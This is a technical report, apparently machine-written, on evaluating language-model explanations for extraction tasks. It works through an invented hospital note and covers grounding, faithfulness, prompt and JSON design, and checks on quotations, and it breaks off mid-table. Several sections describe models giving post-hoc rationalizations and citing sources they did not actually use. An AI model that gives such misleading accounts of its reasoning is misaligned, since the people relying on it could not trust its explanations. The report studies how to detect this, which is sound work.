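# Evaluating language model explanations of whole inputs and of individual extracted items

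## What is being judged when a model explains itself

A large language model is a program that learns to generate text from a very large body of writing. People use these models to answer questions about a whole text or to extract particular items from it, such as every drug that made a patient ill. They can also ask the model for its reasons, and it usually gives a fluent explanation. That explanation can be judged by whether the text supports it, whether competent readers find it good, and whether it gives the actual reason for the model's decision. These are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

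A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for both the reasons a model gives for an output and the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Those steps are usually called chain of thought, but "written reasoning" is plainer and does not assume that the steps are the thinking. Users may see only a summary of the written reasoning, which adds a second layer of description.

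### An invented hospital note

The hospital note below is invented, and so is everything the model does with it.

> Admitted with chest infection. Day 1: started amoxicillin. Day 3: widespread itchy rash on trunk. Stopped amoxicillin; rash gone by day 5. Takes lisinopril for blood pressure since March; dry cough since April, before this illness. Switched to losartan. Codeine after hip surgery in 2019 caused vomiting.

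A user gives the model a clinical note and asks, "Does this note report a drug reaction?" The model answers yes and explains, "The patient developed a rash two days after starting amoxicillin, and the rash cleared after the drug stopped." It then extracts two items.

| Item | Quotation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: amoxicillin, rash | "Day 3: widespread itchy rash on trunk" | The rash appeared two days after the first dose and cleared after the drug stopped. |
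| B: lisinopril, cough | "dry cough since April" | Dry cough is a common side effect of this class of drug. |

The quotations are evidence spans, which are passages of the input that an explanation quotes or points to. The sentence justifying the "yes" is an input-level explanation, an account of why the model gave its answer about the whole text. Each reason in the table is an item-level explanation, an account of why the model extracted that item. The table has no row for the codeine because the model missed it.

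A single system can explain both individual extracted items and the whole input. In *EviGen* (2026), a language model writes a section on each observation from a patient's record, with a verbatim quotation, brief reasoning and a score for the observation's contribution. It then writes a synthesis that connects the observations. The standard vocabulary does not separate these two levels. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) uses "local" for explanations of particular outputs, which covers both levels.

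### Grounded, plausible, faithful

An explanation is grounded when the input text supports it, plausible when it convinces a human reader, and faithful when it accurately describes what caused the model's output. Item A is enough to show that these three properties are distinct.

An explanation can be grounded but unfaithful. Amoxicillin and rash occur together so often in medical writing that a model might produce item A from the drug's name alone, then attach the first sentence that contains the word "rash". The explanation is grounded because the quotation is real and supports the item, but it is unfaithful because the quotation played no part in the extraction. Readers can't detect this fault from the explanation itself, because a faithful explanation could have used exactly the same words.

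The model could instead have given this reason: "The patient has a known penicillin allergy, and hives appeared within an hour of the first dose." A doctor who does not open the note may well accept it, because amoxicillin is a penicillin and the timing fits an allergy. But the note mentions neither a known allergy nor hives within an hour of the first dose, so the explanation is plausible without being grounded.

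A faithful explanation can be unconvincing. Suppose the model lists any antibiotic mentioned in a note that contains the word "rash". Then "amoxicillin is an antibiotic and the word rash appears in the note" accurately describes what the model does, but a pharmacist would reject it, since the same rule would list an antibiotic even when a nettle sting caused the rash. Someone looking for the model's mistakes would want that explanation more than either of the others.

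Grounding needs more than a genuine quotation. If the note had contained "no rash on day 1", a model could quote "rash on day 1" word for word and still have no support for item A. *VERGE* (2026), which extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes, therefore checks separately that a quotation appears in the note and that its context supports the finding.

Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may persuade a layperson where a doctor sees flawed reasoning. Sometimes a reader needs only a little attention, not expertise, to spot the flaw. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) asked a model for 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54 and got 0.8117, when the sum is about 0.742. When they asked for an explanation, the model wrote that the two fractions come to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. This looks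 like a worked solution, but both additions are wrong. Kunz and Kuhlmann think that models imitate the human explanations in their training text, which pick out one or two causes and add illustrations to help the listener. If so, we should expect a model's explanation to resemble a human one, however the model produced its answer.

Experiments on citations suggest that something close to the idle quotation is common. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that retrieve documents, pass them to a model and ask for an answer with citations. They took a short phrase from the model's own answer, added it to the end of a different document and ran the question again. Command R+, which Cohere trained for this kind of work, cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the model had rated that document relevant but had not cited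 it, and in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control without the pasted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved to the text containing the pasted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets about Wikipedia text, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages.

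The drop from 57% has several possible causes, since the model, the choice of phrase and the scoring all changed. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model that cites it might be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. The true rate is therefore uncertain. Still, because the citation can change while the answer stays the same, a correct quotation is not enough to infer that the model used the quoted text.

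### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

If reading an explanation can't reveal that a quotation played no part in the model's reasoning, more or better readers won't help. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that to tell by inspection whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, a person would already have to understand that reasoning, and so wouldn't need the explanation. Raters can only report whether the explanation convinces them, which is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human-made answer keys, because a key records what the model should have done, while a faithful explanation of a wrong output has to describe the mistake.

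Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against judging whether an explanation is true to the model by measuring whether people do better work with it. A system could highlight words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so their accuracy would rise, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. That system is at least useful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worse case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's real grounds.

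There is some evidence that faithful explanations also tend to be convincing to people. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by editing the input so that the answer would change, and an explanation counted as faithful if the edit did change it. Each doubling in model size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points in faithfulness, and the larger models' explanations also overlapped more with human ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used a different test, found no clear trend with size among proprietary models. Even with a strong correlation across models, a doctor who approves of the reason given for item A still could not tell whether that particular reason is faithful.

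The remaining option is to experiment on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests then in use rested on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to all three for language models, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, deleting a comma can change an answer, and a model may use what it learned in training to give the same answer after the relevant words are removed.

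Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness can be assessed without looking inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal it, and examines the model's internal components. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the available tests as proxies, each with its own assumptions, and notes that their results can vary between tasks and models. Evaluators without access to the model's internals have to rely on proxies, and should state which one they used.

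No explanation will pass every test. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will diverge from that process on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore thought it unproductive to keep refuting methods by counter-example. They called for degrees of faithfulness, which might differ across models, tasks and regions of inputs. For the hospital model, finding that the quoted sentence mattered in most rash extractions but few cough extractions would help people decide when to rely on the explanations. Concluding only that the explanations are unfaithful would probably be correct, but it wouldn't help with that decision.

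### The other meaning of "faithful"

Papers on summarization and extraction often use "faithful" to mean what this report calls "grounded". In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark every span of a news summary that the article did not support. Those spans counted as "unfaithful" regardless of how the model had come to write them. One summary correctly placed the London mayoral election in 2016, but the article did not give the year, so in their terms the year was factual but unfaithful.

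Item B raises the same difficulty. Dry cough is a common side effect of drugs like lisinopril, but this fact appears nowhere in the note. Maynez and colleagues accepted background knowledge where it is correct. A hospital that audits its records might not, and it has to decide whether to accept such knowledge before anyone starts checking.

Recent papers still use "faithful" to mean supported by a source. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between a summary and its source document, and *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) measures a citation's faithfulness by how close the cited span is in meaning to the claim. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes both senses of the word, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025)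 observes that many researchers confuse them. Wallat and colleagues distinguish the two carefully, but even they define a faithful citation as one that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, so their term covers both senses.

The quickest way to tell which sense a paper uses is to look at what it compares the explanation with. A comparison with the source text measures grounding, but only a comparison with the model's behaviour or internals gives evidence about faithfulness.

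### Why each level needs its own evaluation

The answer to the question about the hospital note is yes if the note contains at least one drug reaction. The model's input-level explanation cites the rash, and it can explain the answer well even if the model extracted item B for an absurd reason. If either the rash or the cough is deleted from the note, the answer should stay yes because the other remains. An evaluator who removed one passage at a time could therefore conclude that neither mattered to the answer, though each may be decisive for its own item.

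Extraction scores show a comparable gap. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), an older type of language model had an F1 score of 0.943 for coarse labels on whole documents and 0.675 on a fine-grained task with individual mentions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.) These scores measure extraction, not explanation. The labels also became finer as the unit became smaller, so the scores don't isolate the effect of moving from documents to mentions.

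Items from one note are also not independent. They come from the same text and often from the same run of the model, so one misread abbreviation can cause errors in several of them. Fifty notes with six items each therefore provide fewer than three hundred independent trials. Khan and Bhuyan had up to seven cited claims from a single question. They computed their margins of error by resampling whole questions, because treating the claims as independent would have made the margins too narrow. The equivalent for the hospital model is to resample whole notes.

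The model did not extract the codeine, so it wrote no reason for it, and a rater has nothing to score. A model that extracted only the most obvious reactions could therefore earn excellent item-level ratings. Someone has to read the whole note to find what is missing. In *EviDx* (2026), physicians auditing a collection of medical evidence rated each extracted span and separately judged whether each case lacked evidence that the diagnosis needed. 91.8% of the span judgements were favourable on both relevance and usefulness, but in 13 of the 100 cases a majority of the physicians found minor evidence missing, which the span ratings could not have shown.

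An evaluation therefore begins by eliciting explanations of the whole input and of each extracted item. It then checks that the quoted evidence appears in the note, because experts should not spend time on quotations that do not exist, but it still counts these failures in the results. Experts rate what remains for quality, not faithfulness. The evaluation then tests faithfulness by changing the input or removing the evidence and running the model again. These tests also need to be validated on cases where it is already known which explanations are faithful. The final report scores each property separately at each level, because a combined score would make a model look average if its quotations were excellent but its stated reasons had no effect on its output.

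## Asking for explanations of a whole input and of each extracted item

Asking a model for its reasons can change its answer. Someone who adds "and explain why" to a hospital's working extraction prompt may therefore be evaluating a different system from the one the hospital uses. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for an explanation lowered accuracy, and another in which the words "Please answer this question" lowered it.

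An evaluator can easily check whether asking for reasons changes what the model extracts by running it on the same notes several times with the request and several times without it, then comparing the item lists. Repeated runs of one prompt will differ a little. If the lists differ more than that between the two prompts, the request changed the extraction, and the explanations apply to the items extracted with the request, not to those extracted without it.

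### Before or after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a reason written before the answer can shape that answer. When the answer comes first, the model can fit the reason to it. For example, after writing "lisinopril, cough", the model has to fill in the reason field, and it can do so with a sentence about common side effects.

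That seems to favour putting the reason first, but a reason written first can still be false. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish an answer that depends on the explanation from an explanation that correctly describes what led to the answer. Only text written before the answer can influence it, but an explanation written afterwards may be accurate. Conversely, the hospital model could write two careful sentences about the timing of the rash and then extract amoxicillin because of its name.

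Siegel and colleagues also inserted single words into inputs and measured how much the models' answer probabilities changed. When models explained before answering, they were more confident in their answers, and fewer insertions had a moderate effect. An evaluator who tests explanations by changing the note should expect fewer small, informative shifts when the model explains first.

The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, averaged the scores of four older models on six benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer raised accuracy on school maths problems from 0.246 to 0.809. It made almost no difference on commonsense questions (0.760 and 0.756) or on judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.593 and 0.591). Reading a hospital note is probably closer to the last two tasks.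 Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared prompting with and without step-by-step reasoning for 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, and concluded that step-by-step reasoning fails in this setting.

If a system is already in use, it is better to ask for the reasons after it has answered and leave the original prompt unchanged. For a new system, it is worth testing whether to ask for reasons before or after the answer, using notes with known answers.

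### One call or several

Asking for the reasons in a second call is the surest way to avoid changing the answer. But the second call can produce a good reason from just the note and the finished item list, so that reason may not reflect how the model chose the items.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose that the model first write a reasoning text. One call then uses the input and that text to produce the answer, and a separate call uses them to produce the explanation. Neither call receives the other's output, so if the answer and explanation agree, it is because both are based on the same input and reasoning text.

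Researchers trained five open models to imitate simple classifiers, including a random decision tree with seven levels. The explanations spelled out each step down the tree and ended with a verdict, so a program could compare that verdict with the model's answer. When the answer and explanation did not share a reasoning text, the explanations reached the correct verdict at least 97% of the time, but the answers were right only about half the time. The two agreed in 44% to 51% of cases, so a user would often have read a correct justification for an answer the model had not given.

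With the shared text, agreement rose to between 99.5% and 100%, and the answers became more accurate, at 72% to 88%. The explanations' accuracy fell to the same range because they now repeated the answers' mistakes, as explanations of wrong answers should. Cahlik and colleagues also flipped individual steps in one model's reasoning text, and almost every change carried over into both the answer and the explanation.

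This is good evidence that both outputs depended on the shared text, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that text. The reasoning also contained the final verdict, so the explanation call had access to the answer, though not to the answer call's wording. The models were also trained for this purpose, on tasks where a short string of decisions contains everything that matters, so we shouldn't expect 100% agreement from a general model reading discharge notes.

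The design is still worth copying. An evaluator can ask the hospital model for visible working notes on every drug in the text, then give those notes to one call that fills in the item list and another that lists and explains the reactions. Any item that appears in only one of the two lists needs checking. The working notes have to be ordinary output, because if a provider shows only a summary of the model's written reasoning, the user cannot pass on the full text.

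The model can also explain each item in a separate call. This stops it from copying a reason from the item above, but a note with six items then needs at least seven calls, and the model can no longer compare each reason with the others.

### What a required format costs

Most extraction systems need output that software can read, usually JSON, a text format with named fields. The prompt can ask for JSON, or the software can enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step, every token that would break the format. Researchers disagree about which of these two methods makes the model's output worse.

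In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy lost with structured output to the prompt's request for a format. Accuracy on their reasoning tasks averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but accuracy still fell, so malformed output does not explain the loss. Six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all lost accuracy on average. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format but the software did not enforce it.

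Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement is harmless under certain conditions. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and suppose that the correct answer is among the permitted ones. At step t the permitted tokens have a total probability Z_t, which is at most 1. Blocking the rest and rescaling divides the probability of the correct token by Z_t, so over the whole answer

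P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, unconstrained) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T),

which can't be smaller than the unconstrained probability. If the hospital model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "possibly" 0.1, and the format permits only yes or no, the chance of "yes" rises to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

However, the proof doesn't apply when the reason is inside the JSON, because the constraint can then change the reason too. A list of permitted drug names that omits codeine would also make it impossible to extract codeine correctly. Within those limits, the experiments agree with the proof. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding, and restricting fields to valid kinds of answer gave the most consistent gains.

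*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite on three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points, whereas enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Three models are too few to overturn the larger studies, but a loss of 25 points is a good reason to test the exact model and software before relying on a general result.

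The size of the schema (the list of fields and what may go in them) matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard maths problems and a 1,774-character prompt that asked for the problem, known values, approach, checked steps and answer as separate fields. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues tested the same model on maths with a simpler JSON format and found a small gain. Much of the difference probably comes from Fan's token limit, which cut off many of Haiku's replies. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when it had room to finish, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing.

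Fan's most useful result for extraction is that GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% with forced function calling, a common setting in which the model must reply by filling in a function's arguments. It did worse in this setting because it wrote the arguments immediately, without space to reason first.

Letting the model reason in plain text and fill in the fields afterwards recovers most of the loss, about 80% for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini in Fan's tests. Lee and colleagues found that a second call for formatting significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, while switching on the models' built-in reasoning improved them in 43 and worsened them in 11. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a second call nearly doubles the number of tokens, but a single call that starts enforcing the format only after the reasoning adds fewer than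 15 tokens.

If the whole reply has to be JSON, the reason field should come before the answer field. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the harm to formats that make a model give its answer before it has finished reasoning.

Almost all of this evidence comes from maths, logic and science questions. Lee and colleagues think that simple extraction may suffer less, which seems likely. But a list of six reactions with five fields each is larger than most of the structures in these experiments.

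### What kind of explanation to request

Free text can express a relation between facts. "The rash appeared two days after the first dose and cleared after the drug stopped" connects four facts, and that connection is what makes item A a drug reaction. Quoted spans are much easier to check against the note, but the reader has to supply the connection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes the same weakness in highlighted words, where a score for each word can't show that two words mattered together, so some methods score pairs or groups instead.

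An evaluator can calculate importance scores, for instance by deleting each word and measuring the change in the output, or the model can write them itself ("rash: 9, trunk: 2"). The two kinds are easy to confuse, but scores the model writes are generated text, as open to doubt as any other self-explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that one model's self-explanations for matching database records were much less faithful when its answer was wrong.

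A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output: "I would not have extracted this if the rash had begun before the amoxicillin." A large advantage is that someone can test it by editing the note. But it covers only one change, and clinicians may find a list of such sentences tiresome.

For routine use, the prompt should ask for quotations and one sentence of free text per item, plus a counterfactual for notes sampled for faithfulness tests. It should also set a length limit, the same for every model. Siegel and colleagues varied the instruction from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and found no clear sign that this made explanations better at separating the words that mattered from those that did not. Some faithfulness scores still favoured the short explanations, so a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one may mostly measure length.

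### Worked examples in the prompt

Many prompts include a few sample inputs with answers, and they can also include explanations of those answers. Dhaini and colleagues tested the effect of adding explanations, using six examples per prompt, all questions that the model had previously got wrong. They compared examples without explanations to examples explained by people, by the model itself or by another model.

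| Task | No explanations | Model's own | Another model's | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting sarcasm | 0.587 | 0.556 | 0.801–0.814 | – |
| True/false logic | 0.671 | 0.877 | 0.900–0.916 | – |
| Commonsense questions | 0.791 | 0.753 | 0.780–0.799 | 0.773 |
| Sentence inference | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.608–0.701 | 0.726 |

The large gains are in the first two rows. On the other two tasks, the explanations had little effect, and some hurt performance. The content of the explanations also mattered. Average accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower when the experimenters swapped explanations between examples than when they used examples selected for faithfulness and kept each explanation with its own example.

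On its own, choosing the model's own explanations by faithfulness score raised accuracy by only about one point over a random choice. Dhaini and colleagues used two scores. The first averages three checks, one of which removes key words from the input and tests whether the model detects that information is missing. The second rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and tests whether the model changes its answer to match. The two scores disagreed on about half the explanations. Some of this disagreement arises because the first score labels the top quarter as faithful regardless of how good the whole set is, but the disagreement is still too large to treat either score as the truth.

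Worked examples also influence the content of the explanations. If a pharmacist writes three sample reasons about timing, the hospital model will probably write about timing too, whether or not the extraction depended on it. Evaluators can use examples if they improve the extraction, but should keep them fixed and run a version without them before drawing conclusions from the style of the reasons.

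### An output schema for the hospital note

The record below contains the invented model's output. The evaluator numbers the note's seven sentences before sending it, and "position" refers to those numbers. Software can then find the exact characters, which is safer than asking the model to count them.

```json
{
  "note_id": "N1",
  "answer": "yes",
  "answer_reason": "The patient developed a rash two days after starting amoxicillin, and the rash cleared after the drug stopped.",
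  "answer_based_on": ["A"],
  "items": [
    {
      "id": "A",
      "value": {"drug": "amoxicillin", "reaction": "rash"},
      "evidence": [
        {"quotation": "Day 3: widespread itchy rash on trunk", "position": 3}
      ],
      "reason": "The rash appeared two days after the first dose and cleared after the drug stopped.",
      "confidence": 95
    },
    {
      "id": "B",
      "value": {"drug": "lisinopril", "reaction": "cough"},
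      "evidence": [
        {"quotation": "dry cough since April", "position": 5}
      ],
      "reason": "Dry cough is a common side effect of this class of drug.",
      "confidence": 70
    }
  ]
}
```

This layout assumes that the model has already reasoned in free text. The evidence field is a list because one quotation is often not enough. Sentence 3 shows that there was a rash but doesn't mention amoxicillin, so a complete answer would also quote sentences 2 and 4. The "answer_based_on" field links the input-level explanation to particular items, so a program can check the two levels against each other.

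The prompt should define the confidence number, for example as the chance out of 100 that a pharmacist reading the note would accept the item. Without a definition, a 70 might be the model's confidence in the drug, the reaction or the link between them. The number is also a self-report, so evaluators should compare it with how often items at each confidence level are correct.

### Asking about items that are not there

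The codeine reaction has no row in this output. It is better to save the item list first and ask about absent items in a new call than to add a field for "candidates considered and rejected". The model can't list a candidate it overlooked, and the extra field may change what it extracts.

The list of drugs to ask about has to come from elsewhere, such as a human reader or a program that matches the note against a dictionary of drug names. A suitable prompt would be:

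> For each drug below, does the note report a reaction to it? Answer "yes", "no" or "drug not in note". Quote the supporting words and their sentence number, or write "none", and give a one-sentence reason.
>
> amoxicillin, lisinopril, losartan, codeine, ibuprofen

Losartan is included because it appears in the note without a reported reaction, and ibuprofen because it does not appear in the note. If the model reports a reaction to either drug, we can conclude little from its "yes" for codeine.

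The wording is deliberately neutral. "Why did you leave out codeine?" presupposes that the model considered codeine and decided against it, and the model will probably give a confident reason whether or not it did. If the model answers the neutral question with "yes" and quotes from sentence 7, it can recognize the reaction when asked about the drug. If it answers "no, vomiting is an expected side effect", the prompt may need a clearer definition of a drug reaction. Neither answer establishes why the first run missed the reaction.

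### Common failures

Four faults are worth looking for before any expert reads the explanations. Each has an invented example from the hospital note.

| Fault | Example | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The reason restates the item | "Amoxicillin caused a rash, which is a drug reaction." | Does the reason add any fact to the drug and the symptom? |
| One reason serves several items | Item B: "The symptom appeared after the first dose and cleared after the drug stopped." | Compare the reasons within each note for near-identical wording. |
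| A quotation is silently paraphrased | "itchy rash across the trunk on day 3" | Search the note for the exact words. |
| The two levels contradict each other | "The only drug reaction in this note is the rash," above a list that includes item B | Compare the answer and its reason with the item list. |

The copied reason does the most harm here because it adds a claim that isn't in the note, that the cough went away. But two items can properly share a reason, so a person should check the note when the wording is similar, and the similarity should not count as an error by itself. The paraphrase may be medically harmless, but it is no longer a quotation, and it needs the stricter checks that evidence spans get.

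The model's actual input-level reason mentions only the rash, so it would contradict item B only if it were presented as a complete list of reactions. An input-level answer of "no" always contradicts a non-empty list of extracted items.

A better prompt can reduce these faults. For example, asking the model to "name the words that connect the drug to the symptom" makes it harder for the model to write a restatement. But if evaluators correct faulty outputs by hand or rerun the model until a clean one appears, and the real system doesn't, the evaluation leaves out faulty explanations that the real system would produce.

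### What to record for repetition

Small differences in a set-up can move the results a good deal. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B three versions of the same instruction, one of which merely reordered the sentences of another. Its accuracy in JSON averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 27 points. Fan found that GPT-4o-mini's baseline shifted by up to about 6 points between batches of the same test, and so compared results only within a batch. Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs:

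- the exact model version and the dates of the runs, because a provider can change the model behind a product name
- the full prompt, including the schema, worked examples and any system instructions
- the sampling settings, such as temperature (which controls how much the output varies), the token limit and the amount of built-in reasoning
- whether software enforced the format, and how many replies failed to parse or hit the token limit
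- the number of runs per note, with every output saved, including the failures
- whether the saved reasoning text is the model's raw output or a summary.

The effect of a token limit can be mistaken for a failure of the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* traced an impossibly low early score of 0.272 to a limit that had cut off the model's reasoning.

A temperature of zero reduces variation but does not remove it, so an evaluator should run each note several times, perhaps five, and keep each explanation with the output it explains. If codeine appears in two runs out of five, the model's extraction is unstable, but a single run would show only a success or an omission. The model may also give different reasons for extracting the same item. Its explanation for item B might cite a known side effect in one run and the April date in another, and an evaluator who saved only the first explanation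 would miss the difference.

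## Checking that the quoted evidence exists and supports the item

Each item in the hospital model's output has a quotation and a sentence number. A program can check whether the quotation appears in the note, but a reader has to decide whether the passage supports the item.

### Finding the quotation in the note

The program starts with an exact search. Item A's quotation, "Day 3: widespread itchy rash on trunk", appears character for character in sentence 3, so it passes. Item B's quotation also passes.

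If the exact search fails, the program normalizes both texts, removing differences that don't affect the meaning, and searches again. *FinGREAT* (2026), which evaluates models on company filings, standardizes Unicode characters and punctuation, ignores capitalization and collapses repeated spaces. Medical text needs more care, because deleting all punctuation turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg". Models also shorten quotations with an ellipsis. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation that otherwise matches. Readers should still see the missing words, because omitting a word such as "no" could reverse the meaning.

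If normalizing doesn't help, the program can accept an approximate match whose similarity score is above a stated threshold. A common score is 2M/T, where M is the number of words that match in the same order and T is the total number of words in the two passages. Identical passages score 1. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses the novelty of research papers, accepts quotations that score above 0.6. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) requires at least 0.8 on its own similarity score, and tries approximate matching only on quotations of five or more tokens. Item B's "dry cough since April" has four words, so under that rule it would have to match exactly or after normalizing.

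Suppose the hospital model had written "Day 8: widespread itchy rash on trunk". Six of the seven words match, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86, and the wrong date passes at either threshold. The paraphrase "itchy rash across the trunk on day 3" is medically harmless, but only three words match in order, so it scores 6/15, or 0.40, and fails. *FinGREAT* warns that its overlap score measures neither meaning nor the accuracy of numbers. It is sensible to require numbers, drug names and negations to match exactly at every step.

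Evaluators should report the similarity formula and the length of the compared text along with the threshold, because the threshold alone doesn't define the test. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), for example, uses a threshold of 0.85 on characters, but compares each quotation with stretches of the document that are 50 characters longer than the quotation. Item A's quotation has 37 characters, so even a perfect copy would score at most 2 × 37/(37 + 87), or about 0.60. With one mistyped letter, the quotation would therefore fail both the exact and the approximate search.

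The format of the source can matter more than any of this. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counted 6.14% of evidence spans as invented at a threshold of 70%, and 7.74% at 80%. Excluding evidence from tables and figures lowered those rates to 0.63% and 1.44%. Some of the spans counted as invented may have been the model's paraphrases of a table, or table text that the PDF software had garbled. For a hospital note, the program should search the exact text the model received, and the evaluator should report medication charts separately.

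Working systems often remove or repair quotations that don't match the source. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) discards a span if matching it to the source takes more word changes than 15% of its length, or more than ten. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) replaces the model's wording with the closest sentence in the source. Both practices can help users, but the evaluator should keep the model's original wording and record whether it matched exactly, after normalizing, approximately or not at all.

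### Judging whether the passage supports the item

A quotation can fail in several ways, and each has a different remedy. The examples below are all possible quotations for item A.

| Verdict | Quotation for "amoxicillin, rash" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | "hives within an hour of the first dose" | The note contains no such words. |
| Real but irrelevant | "Takes lisinopril for blood pressure since March" | It concerns another drug and no rash. |
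| Relevant but insufficient | "Day 3: widespread itchy rash on trunk" | It establishes the rash but doesn't mention amoxicillin. |
| Sufficient | Sentences 2, 3 and 4 | They give the drug, the rash, the timing and the recovery. |

A real quotation can also contradict an item. If the model had attributed the cough to amoxicillin, the quotation "dry cough since April, before this illness" would be evidence against that item.

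Zhang and colleagues found that insufficient quotations are now a much bigger problem than invented ones, at least for larger models. They gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and 222 synthetic questions, and asked for a verbatim quotation after every claim. A program checked the quotations. A model judge then saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether the quotations supported all, part or none of the claim, or contradicted it.

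Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% and partially supported almost all the rest. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had trouble quoting accurately, since only 69.0% of its citations passed the verbatim check.

Most of Opus 5's unsupported details were in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of them. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the model's share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Item A has the same fault, and the remedy is to ask the model for every passage needed to establish the drug, the reaction and the link between them. If the model invents a quotation instead, a different model may be needed.

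Deciding whether a passage is relevant is harder. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024), in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, trained models to find posts that showed symptoms of depression and to extract the phrases that indicated them. From one post, the model extracted a remark about being unable to avoid thoughts of someone's death. The phrase concerns death, as suicidal ideas do, but the experts rejected it because it gave no information about whether the writer had that symptom.

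Two psychologists and a speech therapist had trained together on what counted as relevant, yet they accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of the same 209 extracts. Of these extracts, 154 were accepted by at least two of the three. The support score therefore depends partly on who gives it, and should be reported with agreement statistics, like any expert rating.

A reader should judge each quotation twice, first alone and then in the note. Reading it alone shows whether it is sufficient evidence for the item, because the reader can't unconsciously supply missing information from the next sentence. The second reading catches misleading excerpts, such as "rash on day 1" taken from "no rash on day 1".

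### Scoring evidence against spans that experts marked

If experts have marked the passages that support each item, an evaluator can measure how closely the model's evidence matches theirs. For each item:

precision = words marked by both / words marked by the model

recall = words marked by both / words marked by the experts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The count should use each word's position in the note, because "amoxicillin" and "rash" both occur twice. Suppose the experts mark sentences 2, 3 and 4 for item A. Those sentences have 4, 7 and 7 words, for a total of 18 out of the note's 47.

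| Evidence for item A | Precision | Recall | F1 |
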